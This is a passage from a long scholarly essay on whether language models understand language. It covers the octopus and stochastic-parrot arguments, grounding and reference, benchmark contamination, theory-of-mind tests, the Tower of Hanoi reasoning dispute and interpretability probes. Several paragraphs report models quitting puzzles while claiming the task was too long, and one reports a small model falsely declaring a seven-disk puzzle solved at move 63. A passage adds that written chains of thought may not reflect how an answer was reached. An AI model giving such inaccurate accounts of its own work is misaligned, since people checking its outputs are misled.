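The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this reasoning to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), where "NLU" means natural language understanding. In their story two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how B will reply. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

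When A chats about her day, O does well because its replies only have to fit the conversation. Later A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. O has never seen a coconut or a rope, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said in similar exchanges. A may be satisfied, but Bender and Koller think she supplies all the meaning herself. Finally a bear attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. To answer, O must connect words with real objects and reason about them, and Bender and Koller predict that it will fail. GPT-2, a model from 2019, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when they typed in a similar plea.

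Their explanation depends on how they define meaning. Let E be the expressions of a language, and I the communicative intents that people use them to convey, such as giving someone information or getting them to do something. Meaning is then a relation

M ⊆ E × I,

that is, a set of pairs (e, i) in which people can use the expression e to convey the intent i. To understand e is to work out i. Someone who says "It's cold in here" may want to report the temperature or may want a listener to close the window. To work out which, the listener relies partly on the sentence's conventional meaning, which stays the same on every occasion. Bender and Koller describe this with another relation, C ⊆ E × S, where S contains the conventional meanings.

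Both relations connect language to something outside it. Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on expressions doesn't have enough information to learn either relation, and that adding more text doesn't help. They therefore claim that O learns no meaning and that a sufficiently sensitive test will reveal this.

### What "stochastic parrot" meant

In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which also covers the environmental impact of large models and the biases in their training data. "Stochastic" means involving chance. They define a language model as a system trained to predict strings of text, and say that it haphazardly joins sequences of linguistic forms from its training data, using probabilities of how these forms combine, "without any reference to meaning". The commentator SE Gyges points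 out in *Polly Wants a Better Argument* that the claim about meaning rests on Bender and Koller's paper. The parrot metaphor adds no further argument for it.

People often use "stochastic parrot" to say that language models only repeat what someone has already written. But "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) describes models as "haphazardly" combining pieces of text, so a model that writes a new sentence doesn't refute it. There is, however, evidence that trained models don't combine text haphazardly. Millière and Buckner report an experiment in which researchers trained models only on text where each verb stood next to its subject. The models still chose the correct verb form when other words separated the two, as in "The keys to the cabinet are". This doesn't show that the models learned any meaning, because Bender and Koller had already accepted that models learn a good deal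 of grammar, which they count as form.

Others defend the slogan by saying that engineers train a model to predict tokens, so predicting tokens is all it does. Millière and Buckner call this kind of argument the redescription fallacy. By the same reasoning, natural selection favours animals that leave more offspring, so producing offspring is all that any part of an eagle does. But an eagle's eye helps it reproduce by letting it see rabbits. Other abilities may likewise help a network predict tokens.

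Bender and Koller's octopus argument doesn't commit this fallacy, because it starts from what the training data contain and not from the training objective. Millière and Buckner accept that, given certain assumptions about meaning, facts about the data could settle some questions before anyone trains a model, so the octopus argument needs a separate answer.

### What the messages leave out

Gyges calls Bender and Koller's argument circular. They define meaning as a relation to something outside language, observe that the training data contain only language, and conclude that a model cannot learn meaning from the data. But the conclusion doesn't follow from the definition alone. Astronomers have learned what distant stars are made of from little more than their light. Text also carries traces of the world its writers lived in, and a learner might work back from them to that world. Bender and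 Koller also need the premise that these traces are not enough.

A version of that premise seems true. Suppose that someone replaced the two islands and everything on them with their mirror images, and also exchanged the meanings of "left" and "right". A and B would send exactly the same messages as before. O therefore can't tell from the messages which side "left" refers to, although a small child learns this when her father taps her left hand. In Bender and Koller's terms, the probability that O sees an expression e is

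P(e) = Σ_i P(i) P(e | i),

where P(i) is how often people have the intent i and P(e | i) is how often they use e to convey it. O can estimate only the left-hand side. If one exchanges two intents throughout the right-hand side, the sum stays the same, so P(e) cannot show which intent is which.

Yet O can still learn that left is the opposite of right, that most people write with the right hand, and that someone who turns left four times ends up facing the way she started. That may be enough for O to give A good advice, since A knows which side is left and can apply the advice herself. So the mirror example supports the claim that text doesn't determine what words refer to, but it gives no reason to expect O to fail when A asks for help with the bear.

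Bender and Koller's reason is that people constantly have new things to say, so an octopus that hadn't learned meaning would need to memorise infinitely many messages with their replies. But a system can also compute new replies from regularities in the text, and language models must do this to some extent because their storage is limited. Evidence from language models also counts against Bender and Koller's prediction. Gyges notes that some models trained only on text can explain how to build a catapult. An early version of GPT-4, which had supposedly learned only from text, explained how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. It suggested putting the eggs in a three-by-three grid on the book, the laptop on the eggs, the bottle on the laptop and the nail on the bottle cap. The octopus has only two people's telegrams to learn from, so it might still fail where GPT-4 succeeds.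 But Bender and Koller said that the amount of text makes no difference.

Bender and Koller had considered what to say if such a prediction failed in translation. By 2020 engineers could train translation systems on separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples. Bender and Koller acknowledged that their view would seem to be contradicted if these systems became as accurate as those trained on translations. They suggested the result might show, surprisingly, that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. A defender of their view could say the same about advice on bears. But anyone who concludes after each success that the task never required meaning can't also count failures at such tasks as evidence that meaning is absent.

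Harnad has been more consistent. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), he admits that ChatGPT's abilities surprised him but still denies that it understands, because it has no direct connection through senses and movement to the things it writes about. This argument doesn't depend on finding a question that ChatGPT gets wrong. He suspects that language contains constraints that show up only in enormous quantities of text and help the model do so well without that direct connection.

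### Borrowed reference

The mirror example matters only if O has to work out for itself what its words refer to. Many philosophers think speakers don't have to do this. According to Saul Kripke, someone first gives a thing a name, and the name passes from speaker to speaker in a chain that leads back to the thing. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) concludes that a speaker can be radically wrong about who Napoleon was and still refer to him, because the chain began before she was born and doesn't depend on what she believes.

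Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this theory to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023). In their example, Luke has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until he reads the single sentence "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." He texts a friend that Peano proved this. The message is false, because Kurt Gödel proved it, but it is still about Peano. Luke has therefore referred to Peano, though he has never met him and knows almost nothing about him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model can refer to Peano in the same way if it counts as a member of the community that uses the name.

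Kripke's theory also requires a speaker to intend to refer to the same person as whoever she learned the name from did. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) uses this requirement against Mandelkern and Linzen. Someone can intend to refer to Peano while knowing nothing about him, so Luke's ignorance doesn't show that he could refer to Peano without intending to. Whether a language model can intend anything is disputed.

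Millière and Buckner describe several ways philosophers have tried to get round this difficulty. Koch thinks the model's design can replace the intention, because engineers build the model to continue the patterns of use in its training text. Pepp drops the requirement and argues that people sometimes refer to things involuntarily. Lederman and Mahowald treat a model as a cultural technology whose words derive their meaning from the people who wrote the training text. They admit that this doesn't explain how a model can name something new, such as part of a picture it has just drawn in typed characters, since that name can't be traced to an earlier human use. They suggest that we may credit the model with intentions if doing so best explains its behaviour, but then the theory no longer avoids the question of what the model intends.

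Inherited reference is plausible for ordinary names, but it doesn't give a speaker much understanding. If mechanical repetition is enough for reference, a real parrot that squawks "Peano" refers to Peano. O's word "coconut" refers to coconuts too, since it comes from A and B, but O couldn't pick a coconut out of a pile of mangoes. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) distinguishes having words with linguistic meaning from communicating with them, which requires an intention to communicate. Mandelkern and Linzen may have shown that a model's words keep their conventional meaning, but not that the model can work out what someone wants when she says it is cold.

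### Meaning as a place in a network

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill object to giving reference so much importance. The phrase "perpetual motion machine" has a meaning even though there are no such machines to point to. They think its meaning comes from how the concept relates to others, including energy, friction and impossibility, a view philosophers call conceptual role semantics. People use these relations whenever they write, so text is good evidence of them, and a model might learn them without any contact with physical machines.

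One objection is that roles don't determine truth conditions, which are what the world has to be like for a sentence to be true. "The rope is on the left" has the same connections to other sentences on the original islands and on their mirror images, but it describes different situations. Piantadosi and Hill could reply that contact with the world determines the difference, but then meaning doesn't depend only on role.

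Another objection, concerning holism, is that if every connection contributes to meaning, changing one may change the meaning of every word. A doctor who learns that preeclampsia can begin after the birth would then mean something new by "pregnancy", and wouldn't strictly be contradicting what she used to believe. Supporters can reply that communication requires only similar meanings, but they then have to say how similar and in what respects. Millière and Buckner add that Ned Block, who had earlier defended the view, included links to perception and action in a concept's role, and language models have no such links in any straightforward sense. It is also unclear whether a model that has learned which words occur together can draw the inferences that connect the concepts.

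The linguist Christopher Manning supports the network view with the example of a shehnai. Someone who has never seen or heard one learns part of the word's meaning when told that it is like a traditional Indian oboe. Durt, in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, replies that this works because the learner already knows something about India, oboes and music. He calls the words around a word its "co-text", and the wider situation in which people use it its "context". Someone who had only ever encountered co-text would be in the same position as Harnad's dictionary reader, so the example doesn't show what such a learner could understand. Durt seems right about this, but he also thinks that co-text can make up for missing context remarkably well, because the patterns in what people write are closely connected to the situations in which they write it.

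### What training selects for

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) start with a language model's internal states rather than its words, and ask whether those states can be about anything in the world. They find that writers use "grounding" for several connections, including links between words and sensory representations inside the mind, links from one word to another, and shared understanding between speakers. They think the problem for language models concerns only referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it represents. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees on this point, but he thinks they haven't solved the problem.

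In a 2026 summary of the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière give two conditions for referential grounding:

1. The state carries information about the thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes.
2. Evolution, learning or training selected the state because carrying that information helped the system succeed.

Claude 3.5 Haiku has a feature for preeclampsia. Doctors saw patients with the disease and wrote about them, and the model learned from such writing. That gives the feature an indirect causal link to the disease, much as most people's only link to quarks is through books and teachers. If post-training rewarded accurate medical answers, and the feature survived because it helped to produce them, it would also have the function of tracking preeclampsia. The feature could then be wrong, because it would fail at that function if it became active for a patient who had gallstones instead.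 Without a function, one could equally say that it had correctly detected "preeclampsia or gallstones", and it could never be mistaken about anything.

Post-training often rewards answers that people believe to be accurate, so if the raters share a mistake, training may select states that fit the mistake. This is a real objection, but a medical student also depends on her teachers' beliefs, and nobody concludes that her thoughts are about her teachers rather than diseases. The objection is weaker when a computer checks the answers, because a program that fails its tests earns no reward, whatever people think of it.

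Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on the summary, objects that engineers also tune the internal states of simple industrial controllers to produce successful behaviour. If that is enough for representation, then representation is very common. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this, since they expressly don't claim that grounded states amount to a mind or to an understanding of language. *Understanding AI* (2024), by contrast, applies several philosophical theories of meaning to language models and concludes that they already understand language "at least in an elementary sense". That conclusion requires a theory on which understanding needs little more than meaningful states.

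### Images, bodies and checked answers

If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right about the two conditions for grounding, a model needs neither images nor a body, because post-training on text can satisfy both conditions. Images and a body aren't sufficient either. A model that receives images may still represent only patterns of pixels if its training never selected states for carrying information about the objects shown. Giving a language model a robot body doesn't help if the model only translates spoken instructions into commands for a separate controller. Coelho Mollo and Millière think recent robot models that learn from images, language and movements together are more promising, because their training selects states that help the robot's actions succeed.

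In 1990, Harnad also denied that connecting a symbol system to cameras and other devices is enough to ground it, but he thinks sensory experience is necessary. He accepts that a reader can learn what "zebra" means from a definition, but only if she has already grounded other words through her own senses. He therefore disagrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière about whether other people's contact with the world can entirely replace the learner's own. No benchmark score would settle this, because they could agree on everything a model does and still disagree about what its states mean.

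Bender and Koller's 2020 argument is narrower than its reputation suggests. They used "language model" to mean a system trained only to predict strings. They accepted that a system might learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from dialogues labelled to show whether the speakers had succeeded. They also conceded that programs published with tests could provide "partial grounding" if the developers enabled the system to recognise and interpret the tests.

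Current chatbots receive much of this extra information. Human raters judge whether an answer helped the person who asked, and these judgments resemble the annotated dialogues. Training also uses the results of running programs against tests, and many models learn from images as well as text. The octopus argument, as originally stated, therefore applies to a base model trained only on text and doesn't rule out that these chatbots learn meaning. Gyges infers that current models have access to meaning by Bender and Koller's own standard. This goes too far, because Bender and Koller said a system could learn meaning only to the extent that its data represent what speakers intend. For example, tests on Java programs may teach a model what a Java command does without teaching it anything about coconuts.

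Durt says that a language model has direct access only to written text, even when the text encodes a picture or a video. But the human eye also converts light into nerve signals, and we don't conclude that people see only nerve signals. Similarly, encoding a photograph of a dog as tokens doesn't remove the photograph's causal connection to the dog.

Tools make the case harder to classify. When an agent runs a program and reads the result, it receives information about something that has just happened, not only about what people have written. But these results don't change the model's weights unless training uses them. Coelho Mollo and Millière leave open whether the model itself or the whole system, including its memory and tools, would then represent the world.

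Bender has continued to deny that commercial chatbots understand, including in *The AI Con* (2025), written with the sociologist Alex Hanna. The 2020 argument can't support that denial by itself, because it doesn't cover the ratings, images and tests also used to train these products. Extending the argument would require showing that this additional training still gives a model too little information about what people mean, which depends partly on what particular models have learned from it.

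## Right answers for the wrong reasons

A test measures only a model's performance on one set of questions, but the tester usually wants to know about competence, the ability that would also let the model answer other questions of the same kind. Performance can overstate or understate competence. A medical student who saw the exam paper in advance may answer everything correctly and know little medicine, while a good student may fail because she misread the instructions.

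A language model can answer test questions correctly without understanding them, like a student who saw the exam paper in advance, because its training data contained the questions or, as Millière and Buckner also warn, because it relies on a superficial feature of them. Most disputes about particular tests are about whether the model answered this way or understood the questions.

### Contamination and surface cues

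Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Researchers can look for it using the AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students that sets new problems every year. People scored higher on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 ones, which suggests that the 2025 problems were slightly easier, but *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that language models scored lower on them. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that some of the older problems may have been in the models' training data.

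A surface cue is a feature that usually accompanies the right answer without being what makes it right. Suppose that in a set of medical questions, every pregnant woman with a headache has preeclampsia. A model could get all of these cases right by linking "pregnant" and "headache" to "preeclampsia", and would give the same answer for a pregnant woman with a migraine. Writing fresh questions protects against contamination, but it doesn't remove the cue if the new questions follow the same pattern.

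Careful sceptics therefore claim, as Millière and Buckner explain, that models succeed on cases close to their training examples and fail on other cases. They don't claim that models only repeat what they have stored. A tester can check the sceptics' claim by altering a familiar question so that the usual answer becomes wrong. The new question should be no harder for anyone who understands the original, since otherwise a model may fail only because of the added difficulty.

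### Stories about what people believe

Psychologists use false-belief stories to study theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what other people think. In the classic version, from 1983, a child watches someone put an object in one place and leave the room, then sees it moved to another place. A child who has a theory of mind expects the person to look for the object where they left it. According to Keller and Eisenmann, this ability develops between the ages of four and six.

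In 2024 Strachan and colleagues reported that GPT-4 did as well as people on false-belief stories and better than people at understanding irony. But they had taken their material from earlier studies, which were probably in GPT-4's training data. For Michal Kosinski's study, an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new stories, and GPT-4 solved about as many as a six-year-old does. Chen and colleagues built a test from scratch and found that GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people on every task. Having this material in its training data may have raised GPT-4's scores on the older tests, but it can't explain all of its success.

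The new stories still had the familiar form, so surface cues remained a possible explanation. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, altered the standard stories. In one of these, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so she can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed the original test but failed to recognise that her belief would now be different. Ullman concluded that such models probably do not have a theory of mind.

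In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) made small changes to the transparent-container story, each testing one possible cause of the models' errors. Models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. Many of the errors disappeared when the story stated this outright. Keller and Eisenmann take this as evidence that the models lacked knowledge about the world, since they had never seen a transparent bag, rather than the ability to represent beliefs.

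That reading is plausible, but an added sentence about what the person recognises also makes the story look less like the famous test. It might therefore help a model that had been repeating the famous answer because the stories looked alike. On either reading, the model missed something that people find obvious, and nobody will add such a sentence when a patient's story has an unusual twist.

The best-known failures Ullman reported were GPT-3.5's, and they are no evidence that a 2026 model would fail. Passing the same story today wouldn't show much either, because researchers have discussed the transparent bag in print since 2023 and newer models may have learned the answer in training. Altered tests can become contaminated too, so testers have to keep inventing new alterations.

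### Sums, definitions and debates

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned school arithmetic problems into templates so that they could change the names and numbers but keep the solution steps. The models of the time scored lower when only the numbers changed, and lower still when a problem included an irrelevant detail. For example, if a farmer picks 40 apples on Monday and 30 on Tuesday, the total is 70 even if five are green. A pupil who subtracts the five may have learned a surface cue that works well in textbooks, where every number is usually needed.

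Models have since improved greatly at mathematics, and Millière and Buckner note that the best ones increasingly solve competition problems that require full proofs. They also report in 2026 that the same models can still fail on variations of trick questions such as whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. But they cite a 2023 study for this, so the claim needs newer evidence.

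Another kind of test compares what a model can state with what it can do. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) describes models that answer "keystone" questions about a concept correctly, for example by defining it, and then misapply the concept. A model might explain that a haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables, and then write one with nine syllables in the middle line. Exams for people can rely on a few questions because a student who defines a concept well can usually apply it. If this isn't true of models, a model that passes a professional exam has given weaker evidence of competence than a person with the same mark.

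Not every such failure shows a missing concept. A model reads and writes tokens, which don't correspond to syllables, so it may have the concept of a haiku and still miscount. To tell which explanation is right, a tester has to check whether the errors disappear when the counting is easier. The results also date from 2025, so the rate at which models misapply concepts they define correctly may have changed.

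More recently, de Wynter and Yuan (2026), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, had people debate informally with language models. The models argued coherently and changed the beliefs of both opponents and audiences, although people judged the arguments more critically when they knew or suspected that an AI was involved. The researchers then tested whether the models understood the same debates. The models could not show that they grasped how good an argument was or whether any premise supported it.

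One study of AI models in debates concludes that a system may keep up a convincing debate without knowing what it is talking about. This inference is a little quick, because many persuasive people would also do badly if asked to mark the premises in a transcript. Still, the result casts doubt on persuasiveness as a sign of understanding. It also counts against the assumption that a system without understanding can't have powerful effects, since the models changed people's minds whether or not they understood the debate.

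### Apple's puzzles

Apple researchers published the most widely discussed test of this kind, *The Illusion of Thinking*, in June 2025, and *The Guardian* and *The Wall Street Journal* covered it. Shojaee and colleagues studied reasoning models, which learn in post-training to write a long chain of thought before they answer. To avoid contaminated benchmarks, they used four puzzles of adjustable size and checked every move with a simulator.

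In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers on a line must change sides. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless his own agent is present. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

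The main comparison was between two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its "thinking" mode on and DeepSeek-R1, and versions of the same models that answer without a long chain of thought. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens. The ordinary versions did as well as or better than the reasoning versions on small puzzles. The reasoning versions did better on medium puzzles, and beyond a certain size both kinds failed almost every time. Near that point the reasoning models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left.

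Two further results seemed especially damaging. When the researchers put the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, the models only had to follow it, but they still failed at about the same puzzle size. And Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but failed on a River Crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the model may not have seen many in training. A sceptic would expect this if models succeed only near familiar examples. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models fail to develop reasoning that generalises beyond a certain complexity.

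### The arithmetic of the Tower of Hanoi

To move n disks, a player has to move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and then move the other n − 1 back on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves, then

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1,

and since M(1) = 1, M(n) = 2^n − 1. Each extra disk roughly doubles the work. Fifteen disks need 32,767 moves.

Within days, Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the failures came mostly from the design of the test. Lawsen credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. At Lawsen's estimate of about ten tokens per move, a complete answer for 15 disks would take about 328,000 tokens, five times the limit, so no model could have written one, however well it understood the puzzle.

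Longer answers also leave more room for small errors. The simulator marked an entire answer as failed if it contained one illegal move. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes N moves with probability p^N. At p = 99.9%, the probabilities are as follows.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens, at ten per move | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
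| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1.7% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically zero |

The token limit explains failures from 13 disks upwards. But the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, where the answer fits easily within the limit, as Lawsen admits. The comment suggests that the models stopped early by choice, and in one replication a model broke off its list with "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the sizes above 12 disks and reported that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came at about move 40. In those cases the model had made a mistake and not just cut its answer short.

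Compounding errors explain more of the result than the limit does. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle in 18.2% of attempts. A model would get that score if it made each of the 255 moves with 99.3% accuracy. At the same accuracy, it would solve seven disks 43% of the time, nine disks 3% and ten disks 0.1%. A constant error rate of less than 1% per move could therefore produce what looks like a sudden collapse on a graph.

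Shojaee and colleagues reply that R1 still collapsed when they removed the randomness from its choice of tokens. This doesn't fully answer the point, since a model that always picks the most likely token can still pick wrong ones. Their better evidence is the position of the first error. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve. If its error rate were constant, the first mistake would come at about the same place in both, so its accuracy per move probably fell as the puzzle grew. The models also rarely went back to correct an illegal move, as a person who noticed one would.

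Lawsen's most serious charge was about River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues had tested models on puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that held three people, but with that boat the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs. They had therefore marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. They removed those cases and replied that the models already failed with three pairs, where a solution exists.

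Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They almost always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though the comment reports too few trials for firm statistics. This may not show that they understood the puzzle, because programs that solve it are a standard exercise and certainly appear in training data. Contamination is therefore as much of a worry here as in the tests that sceptics criticise. Shojaee and colleagues compare the request to letting a student use software in an exam on integration by hand.

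### What later experiments found

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time to keep each answer short. The model still ran into trouble at around eight disks, which suggests that the output limit was not the only cause. But in River Crossing, it reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs when the boat held four. These need up to 200 crossings but are easy, because one pair can ferry the others over one pair at a time. The model did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. The length of a solution is therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning a puzzle requires.

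*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) sorted failures on Tower of Hanoi puzzles with up to 12 disks into attempts that went wrong and attempts the model abandoned with a statement that the task was too long. Abandoned attempts made up 73.4% of failures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66.3% for DeepSeek-R1, the two reasoning models at the centre of Apple's study. These results support Lawsen, but the share was only 10.7% for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which both failed mostly by making mistakes. These are shares of each model's failures, so they don't show which model failed more often.

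Igbinedion and colleagues trained a model further on successful solutions that contained no such statements, and it then abandoned the task for this reason less than half as often. Many of the early stops therefore seem to have come from a habit that training can change, so they are weak evidence about whether the model could solve the puzzle.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, examined the mistakes models made when given the solution method and asked for one move at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, OpenAI's o4-mini had a low error rate at every step. In Checker Jumping, it and the newer GPT-5.2 got nearly every step right but failed more than half the time on a few. On those steps, they had usually chosen a legal move but copied out the board wrongly. When copying a long row of identical checkers, o4-mini tended to leave one out and GPT-5.2 to add one.

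The hard steps differed between models, and GPT-5.2 often got such a step right if it started a few moves earlier. A model that misunderstood the rules would not behave like this. Pushkin and Abbé had models look several moves ahead and vote where they disagreed, and with this help GPT-5.2 solved puzzles with 17 checkers of each colour, which take 323 moves each, in 80% of runs. The models in Apple's study, without such help, had collapsed at four checkers of each colour, or 24 moves. GPT-5.2 was running at a low reasoning setting, so its unaided results don't show the best it could do.

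Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, carried the same idea much further. Their system completed more than a million Tower of Hanoi moves, the number needed for 20 disks, without a mistake. A separate call to a language model produced each move, and the system repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead of any other. If each vote is right with probability p, and there is only one rival answer, the right answer wins with probability

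p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

With p = 99% and k = 4, the error rate per move falls from one in a hundred to about one in a hundred million, and the chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves is about 99%. Fairly small models without long chains of thought were enough.

This refutes the claim that language models can't carry out long procedures, but only for models that someone has built a system around. Meyerson and colleagues decided in advance what counted as a step, and finding the steps is a large part of solving an unfamiliar problem. Someone who uses a model without such a system still has to deal with its errors. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), the small model Qwen3-4B worked through a seven-disk puzzle correctly up to move 22, then made an illegal move and continued. At move 63 it output a statement that all the disks had reached the last peg, though a seven-disk puzzle takes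 127 moves and 63 is the number for six disks.

The evidence from these puzzles therefore gives little support to the claim that reasoning models only appear to think. It supports the more modest claim that they are unreliable in ways their best answers don't show. The studies stop at GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so even that claim needs new tests on the newest models of 2026.

### Whether the written reasoning does the work

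The reasons a model gives may be a poor check on its answer. Millière and Buckner report evidence from Subbarao Kambhampati, Kaya Stechly and colleagues that the validity of a chain of thought can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is correct. Some models even did better after training on invalid or meaningless chains than after training on sound ones. So a doctor who accepts a surprising diagnosis because the chain of thought before it cites the right symptoms and draws the right inferences could still be accepting a wrong one.

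This is less odd if a chain of thought helps partly by giving the model more passes through its layers than if it works like a mathematician's notes, in which each line follows from the one before. The extra passes may improve the model's answers even if the words don't express the computation that produces them.

The reasoning a model writes out may not describe the method it used. An invalid chain of reasoning therefore doesn't show that the model reached its answer by luck or by a surface cue, and a valid chain is weak evidence of a sound method.

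Both sides of the dispute over Apple's paper rely on text written by the models, which may be a poor guide to why the models did what they did. Shojaee and colleagues read the chains of thought to find when a model first reached a correct solution, and describe models as "overthinking" easy puzzles and fixating on early mistakes in hard ones. Igbinedion and colleagues count an attempt as abandoned over length when the model writes that length is the reason.

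### People make some of the same mistakes

People's reasoning also depends on things that should not affect it. For example, many people accept the argument that all flowers need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are flowers, because they believe the conclusion. The argument is invalid, since the same reasoning would prove that dogs, which also need water, are flowers. Psychologists call the influence of subject matter on logical reasoning a content effect.

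The best-known example is the Wason selection task. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is A and 7, and most people get it wrong. They do much better when the cards describe people in a bar and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be of legal drinking age, although the logic is the same.

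Millière and Buckner report that Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2024) found similar effects when they gave language models problems of these kinds. The models were more accurate when the logical answer was also believable, and made similar errors when it wasn't. They were also less confident on the problems that people took longer to answer.

These results are a good reply to the argument that a model can't be reasoning if the subject matter affects its logic, because by that standard people can't reason either. A sceptic could accept that people aren't reasoning in many everyday cases, but would then need some other way to distinguish models from people.

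The reply doesn't cover every failure. People don't think that someone looking at a transparent bag of popcorn believes it contains chocolate, and few would say they had finished a puzzle with half the moves left. The comparison is less clear for the long puzzles, because a person who had to dictate 255 moves without seeing the pegs would probably make mistakes too. A fair comparison would put people and models under the same conditions, which tests of models seldom do.

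Similar errors can also have different causes. When people accept the argument about roses, psychologists usually assume that they can follow the logic but that their beliefs interfere. A model might make the same error because it has a general procedure that its stored knowledge sometimes overrides, or because it has no such procedure and only judges which conclusions sound true. Its answers could be the same in both cases, so researchers would have to examine the network itself to tell which.

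## Evidence of internal models of the world

Mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, is easier than neuroscience in one respect. An experimenter can record every number in a network while it processes a sentence, change some of them, and run the sentence again, which nobody can do with a brain. But the numbers aren't labeled, and researchers can easily read too much into them.

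### What makes an internal state a representation

Engineers often use "representation" for any pattern of activity that correlates with some property of the input. Millière and Buckner describe a stricter standard that philosophers have largely converged on. An internal state represents something only if it carries information about that thing, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong.

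Their example is grammatical number. To continue "The keys to the cabinet", a model has to prefer "are" to "is", although the nearest noun is singular. It might do this by representing the subject as plural. To test for the information, experimenters record the activity at one layer for many sentences whose subjects they know to be singular or plural, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. A linear probe calculates

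w · x + b,

where x is the list of activity values, w is a list of weights that the probe learns, and b is a constant. It reads a positive result as plural and a negative one as singular. In geometrical terms, w is a direction in the network's activity. If the probe also classifies new sentences correctly, the layer carries information about the subject's number.

Sceptics rightly object that grammatical information is easy to find in a network. The model's input contains the whole sentence, so the information is there from the start, and a powerful enough probe could learn to derive the grammar even if the model had not. A linear probe can compute much less, so its success is stronger evidence that the model itself represents the grammar. Even then, the model may not use the information the probe finds.

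Experimenters therefore remove the information about grammatical number from the model's internal activity, leave the rest alone, and check whether the model's verbs still agree with their subjects. Lasri and colleagues did this in 2022 and found that agreement got worse, which is strong evidence that the model had been using the information.

The state could be wrong when, for example, a model writes "The key to the cabinets are". If the probe reads "plural" at the verb, experimenters can shift the activity towards "singular" and run the sentence again. If the model now writes "is", it probably made the mistake because its state represented the subject as plural. If the probe had read "singular" all along, the mistake must have another cause. Calling the state wrong also assumes that its function is to track number. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that training gave it this function, which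 works well here because a model that tracks number predicts verbs better.

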